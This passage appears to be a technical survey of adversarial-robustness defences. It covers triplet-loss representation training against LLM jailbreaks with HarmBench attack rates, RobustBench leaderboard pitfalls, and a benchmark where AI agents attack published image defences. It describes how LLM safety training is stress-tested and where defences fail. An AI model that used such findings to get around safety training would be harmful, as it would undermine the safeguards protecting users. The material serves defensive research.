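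Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the loss as

$$L_{CB} = \alpha\,\|u - u'\|^2 + \beta\,\big[\cos(v, v')\big]_+$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the original model's hidden states for a harmless and a harmful exchange, and $u'$ and $v'$ are those of the model in training. The first term keeps harmless states where they were. The second turns harmful states away from their original direction. The cosine is 0.5 when a harmful state is 60 degrees from its original direction and zero at 90 degrees, after which turning it further does not reduce the loss.

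The later method RepBend replaces the cosine with a straight-line distance. This distance can grow without limit, so the loss has no lowest value and training needs a carefully chosen stopping point. The prototype conformity loss for image classifiers has the same flaw.

Simko and colleagues observe that neither method explicitly separates harmless states from harmful ones, and they use two triplet losses to do so. Let $\bar v'$ be the average of the new harmful states in a batch:

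$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \big[d(v', \bar v') - d(v', v) + m_1\big]_+$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \big[d(u', u) - d(u', \bar v') + m_2\big]_+$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are margins. Each harmful state has to be closer to the other harmful states than to its own original position. Each harmless state has to stay closer to its original position than to the harmful group. Pulling all the harmful states together is a partial collapse, but here it is deliberate. If the model can't distinguish one harmful request from another, it can't give a detailed answer to any of them, and is more likely to respond with a standard refusal or warning. A further term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

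A second version trains on harder examples. When a model already refuses plain harmful requests, its hidden states for those requests contain little information about how it behaves when refusal fails. Training therefore alters the hidden states at a randomly chosen layer so that the model would answer the request, then applies the triplet losses to the resulting states. This is similar to latent-layer adversarial training for image classifiers.

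The main tests used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. An attack succeeds if an automatic judge considers the model's answer harmful. The table gives success rates for the more effective of two attacks on the prompt, according to HarmBench's own judge and to another called StrongREJECT:

| Defence | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge |
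|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 52.50% | 40.00% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.75% | 3.75% |
| RepBend | 11.25% | 6.25% |
| Triplet losses | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Triplet losses with harder examples | 3.75% | 2.50% |

On the 80 requests, the two triplet versions differ by only three answers according to the HarmBench judge. Among the added defences, the two judges' counts differ most for circuit breakers, with 11 harmful answers by one count and 3 by the other. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge relies too much on how an answer begins, so it counts answers as harmful when they start by agreeing and then turn into nonsense. Under stronger tests, the four defences had failure rates of 66% to 90% according to the HarmBench judge and 5% to 39% according to StrongREJECT.

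The triplet losses did little damage to the model's general abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 75.4% for the original model, 74.3% with the triplet losses and 74.9% when harder examples were added. Circuit breakers left accuracy unchanged, but RepBend lowered it to 49.1%. On a second open model, Mistral 7B, the triplet defence again beat circuit breakers, though attacks succeeded more often than on Llama.

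## What the shared leaderboards show

RobustBench, a shared robustness test for image classifiers, ranks 98 defended networks and one undefended network by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to already trained networks, has two entries near the top, but each ranks below the network it modifies. All the other hidden-feature methods rank 62nd or lower. Image retrieval and language models have no comparable shared test.

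### How a network gets onto the list

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for the networks they accept:

- The gradient with respect to the image must generally not be zero. This excludes defences that round the pixel values.
- The network must always give the same output for the same image. This excludes stochastic activation pruning, which randomly chooses the activations it keeps.
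- The network must not solve an optimisation problem for each image it classifies, because computing gradients through such a search is difficult or very expensive.

They argue that defences outside these limits often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Each such defence would also need its own adaptive attack, which a standard test can't supply.

An entry also needs a public paper, and its authors must share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Authors who haven't shared a network can temporarily submit their own AutoAttack result, but the maintainers label it unverified and may remove it later.

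### What the columns mean

The AutoAttack column gives the accuracy under the standard set of four attacks. The "best known" column gives the lowest accuracy that any test has found, which determines the ranking. In the April 2026 copy of the list, the two figures are identical for 83 of the 99 entries and differ by at most 0.13 points for another 11. For most networks, then, the "best known" figure is just the AutoAttack result, and it doesn't show that anyone designed an attack for that network and failed to do better.

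A third column flags results that may be unreliable. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this check because Square Attack had lowered the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network by more than 10 points.

Only one other entry has the flag. It adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network, and it scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made on the original network helped reduce the score to 64.20%. The original network scores 66.56%, so the block made it about 2 points less robust, although it had appeared to add almost 5 points.

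The flag can miss overestimates. Neither MeanSparse network has it, although AutoAttack overestimated their accuracy by 2.2 and 3.1 points. The flag's status is "unknown" for 32 older entries, but the scores Croce and Hein published for each attack sometimes show whether an entry would get it. For example, the triplet method TLA had 47.44% accuracy under the strongest single gradient-based attack and 47.41% under all four attacks together. Square Attack can have lowered its accuracy by at most 0.03 points, so TLA would not get the flag.

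The extra-data mark is the easiest to misread. It appears on 26 entries, most of which used additional photographs or a network pretrained on them. Another 22 entries used synthetic images but don't have the mark, presumably because the image generators were trained only on CIFAR-10. The leading network is one of these, and it trained on 300 million synthetic images. The highest entry with neither the mark nor synthetic images ranks 38th, with 58.09% accuracy.

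### The hidden-feature methods

The table below includes feature scattering, which earlier sections have not covered. Zhang and Wang proposed this form of adversarial training in 2019, and it chooses its attacks by how far they move the features of a whole batch of images. Except for the MeanSparse figure, the published scores come from the older table on Croce and Hein's code page. A dash means no comparable score is available. In the names of wide residual networks, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is how many times wider the network is than the standard design.

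| Method | Architecture | Adversarial training | Clean | Published | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading network | WideResNet-94-16 | Yes | 93.68% | – | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | Yes | 93.60% | – | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | RaWideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 93.24% | 72.08% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Hypersphere embedding | WideResNet-34-20 | Yes | 85.14% | – | 53.74% | 53.74% |
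| Latent-layer training | WideResNet-34-10 | Yes | 87.80% | 53.04% | 49.12% | 49.12% |
| TLA | WideResNet-34-10 | Yes | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% | 47.41% |
| Madry's group (baseline) | WideResNet-34-10 | Yes | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| MMC | ResNet-32 | Yes | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% | 43.48% |
| Feature scattering | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all | DenseNet-121 | Probably | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
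| Prototype conformity loss | ResNet-110 | Probably not | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| ClusTR | WideResNet-28-10 | No | 91.03% | – | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| No defence | WideResNet-28-10 | No | 94.78% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse is first in the AutoAttack column, but the network it builds on is first in the "best known" column.

The published scores are even more misleading. Excluding MeanSparse, five methods had published accuracies above the 47.04% listed for the Madry group's network. Feature scattering had the highest, followed by MMC, latent-layer training, k-winners-take-all and TLA. In the last column, only latent-layer training and TLA are still ahead of that baseline, while feature scattering and MMC are now behind it.

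Comparing one model's published score with another's AutoAttack score also distorts the result. When both are tested with AutoAttack, TLA scores 3.4 points above the baseline. Comparing TLA's AutoAttack score with the baseline's published score reduces that lead to 0.4 points, and comparing TLA's published score with the baseline's AutoAttack score increases it to 6. The baseline's AutoAttack score is 3 points below its published score, and TLA's drop is about the same.

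The list also has no entry for the MMC network trained only on clean images, which scored 0.00% under AutoAttack.

### Architecture, data and training settings

Two entries on the list can differ in their loss, architecture, training data and training schedule all at once. Some papers have several entries, which helps to separate these effects. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, which Gowal and colleagues published in 2020, has one 70-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 alone and another of the same design that also used extra photographs. Other papers used the same method to train a small and a large network. These comparisons put the gains from hidden-feature losses in perspective:

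| What changed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs | Gowal's 70-layer network: 57.14% → 65.87% | 8.7 |
| Much larger network | ResNet-18 → WideResNet-34-10, in two papers | 5.3 and 7.0 |
| Twice the width | WideResNet-34-10 → 34-20, in three papers | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Training recipe | Madry's group → a 2022 augmentation method, both WideResNet-34-10: 44.04% → 57.81% | 13.8 |
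| Triplet loss | Madry's group → TLA, both WideResNet-34-10: 44.04% → 47.41% | 3.4 |
| Hypersphere embedding | Early stopping → hypersphere embedding, both WideResNet-34-20: 53.42% → 53.74% | 0.3 |

The comparison between TLA and the Madry group's network is one of the fairer ones, because the two share an architecture and most training settings, and neither used extra images.

But the baseline is weak by later standards. TLA ranks 15th among the 20 listed networks of this architecture that used neither extra photographs nor synthetic images. The Madry group's software library later supplied a 50-layer network that scores 49.25% after ordinary adversarial training. Its architecture is different, so the comparison with TLA isn't exact, but it shows how much the older baseline could be improved without a loss term on hidden features.

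Early stopping, which means using a copy of the network saved before its robust accuracy declines, probably explains much of that room. The early-stopping entry from Rice and colleagues scores 53.42% without a metric loss, 9.4 points more than the Madry group's entry. Its network is also twice as wide, but doubling the width added less than a point in the three papers that allow a direct comparison. If width has a similar effect here, early stopping and other training settings account for more than 8 points.

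The early-stopping network is also the fairest comparison for hypersphere embedding, although different groups trained the two with their own settings. Hypersphere embedding leads it by 0.3 points. The *Bag of Tricks* entry has a larger lead, and its paper examines ordinary training settings such as weight decay. Differences of a few points between separately trained entries are therefore weak evidence that a loss helps.

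The leaderboard offers no fair comparison for MMC, because it lists no network with the same small architecture trained with cross-entropy. Latent-layer training uses the same architecture as the baseline, but perhaps not the same training schedule. The cleanest comparison is between MeanSparse and the networks it modifies, and it is the only one that shows a loss.

The leaderboard entries for the older methods don't show how much those methods would add to a strong modern recipe. The 3.4-point gain from a triplet loss might shrink if the loss fixes some of the same errors as early stopping or extra data, or it might remain intact if the loss fixes different ones. Testing this would take several training runs with and without the loss, using the best current settings for both.

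Croce and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from an earlier version of the list. The best entries were still variants of PGD adversarial training, improved by extra data, early stopping and averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench reports each network's clean accuracy, but not that of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel added this comparison in July 2026. Across 96 entries on this list, the gap between the two averages 7.59 points and ranges from 0.11 to 15.76 points.

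These gaps depend on the accuracy assumed for an undefended network. Bunzel took 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but the undefended network of that design on RobustBench has 94.78%, which changes the gap by more than a point. The average also includes four entries with robust accuracy below 2%, whose defences don't work and which lost little clean accuracy. Removing them lowers the average clean accuracy of the robust networks by less than 0.2 points.

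A larger problem is that the reference networks match the robust networks in architecture but not in training data. Many of the best robust networks trained on millions of added images, which also improves clean accuracy. The gap between them and their references therefore understates how much adversarial training would lower clean accuracy if the references had the same data. Even with the added images, the ten highest entries in the AutoAttack column average 5.85 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier of any design.

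Losses on hidden features seem to account for little of the drop in clean accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and the triplet loss lowered it by another 0.9. Hypersphere embedding is 0.2 points below the early-stopping network, and latent-layer training is 0.7 points above the Madry group's network. ClusTR and the prototype conformity loss have higher clean accuracy than all of these, but almost no robustness.

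Bunzel ranks the networks by the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse the most robust method. MeanSparse also comes first on his other three lists, which cover CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. An attack adapted to MeanSparse removed its lead on the CIFAR-10 list discussed here, so its first places on the other lists are also suspect until someone tests them with an adapted attack.

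### What the list leaves out

Many hidden-feature methods have never appeared on the CIFAR-10 list, including centre loss, adversarial logit pairing, AT2L, the channel-selection methods CAS and CIFS, the Gaussian simplex loss, ANCRA and Adv-DPNP. The only scores for these methods come from their authors or competitors. Their absence isn't evidence that they fail, because their authors may not have submitted a network.

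Readers can roughly compare a paper's results with the leaderboard if the paper uses AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. Adv-DPNP, the 2025 method that uses its prototypes as classifier weights, scored 49.18% with an 18-layer ResNet, which would put it in about 76th place. The best 18-layer ResNet on the list that used no added images scores 52.48%, so Adv-DPNP is not competitive on the wider list, although it is in its own paper's tests.

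The list has hardly changed recently. A copy from April 2026 has no entries from after 2024, and Bunzel also found none in July. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded the last change to the project's code on 31 March 2025. Later papers may therefore have beaten the list's leading score of 73.71%.

The ranking also covers only one kind of attack at one size. Croce and colleagues keep separate lists for ℓ2 attacks and for common corruptions such as fog and blur, and they suggested adding patches and changes to only a few pixels. They also suggested extending the benchmark to image retrieval, but it still covers only classification, and the triplet defences for retrieval have had no comparable independent test.

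Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't always carry over to other image corruptions. An example in the project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, tests four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%, with the early-stopping network lowest. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, because adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in the collection.

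The list doesn't measure confidence either. Croce and colleagues measured the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. It was 4% for the ordinary network, 21% on average for the robust ones and 70% for a network by Pang and colleagues, apparently the one with hypersphere embedding. For most of the robust networks, confidence was lower than accuracy.

The cosines in hypersphere embedding would explain this extreme case. If an image's features point exactly at the right class and are equally far from the other nine, the cosines are 1 and −1/9, and softmax gives the right class a probability of only 25%. Multiplying the cosines by a constant greater than 1 would raise the confidence without changing the predicted class. Croce and colleagues found that this kind of rescaling removed much, but not all, of the difference between robust and ordinary networks.

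### Retesting by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason the "best known" column contains so few of them. Language-model agents could do some of this work, and AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark from Carlini and colleagues, measures how well they do it. The test is easy to score because the result depends only on how many altered images the defence still classifies correctly.

The benchmark's defences came from a search of almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. The search found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after a few hours of work on each project, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from the 46 papers whose code did run. To retest many published defences independently, someone would first have to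 rebuild them.

In the early results, agents broke far more defences when the code was tidy. In the March 2025 version, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on real code broke 21%. By the conference version that summer, Claude Opus 4 had reached 30% on real code, and a combination of agents had reached 37%. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises, close to the older model's 75%, so the progress was mainly in handling real research code.

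When Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the paper that had already broken a defence, its success rate didn't improve much, so not knowing the attack didn't seem to be the main obstacle. The agents still had to understand an unfamiliar project and turn the idea into a working attack.

The 37% is not an estimate of how many hidden-feature defences fail. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included only a few variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the others. They also warn that a successful attack doesn't prove that a published method is broken, because some implementations may be simplified or use poor settings. A failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness, as human experts had substantially weakened all 13 defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study. Better agents could well break many of the defences that these agents could not.
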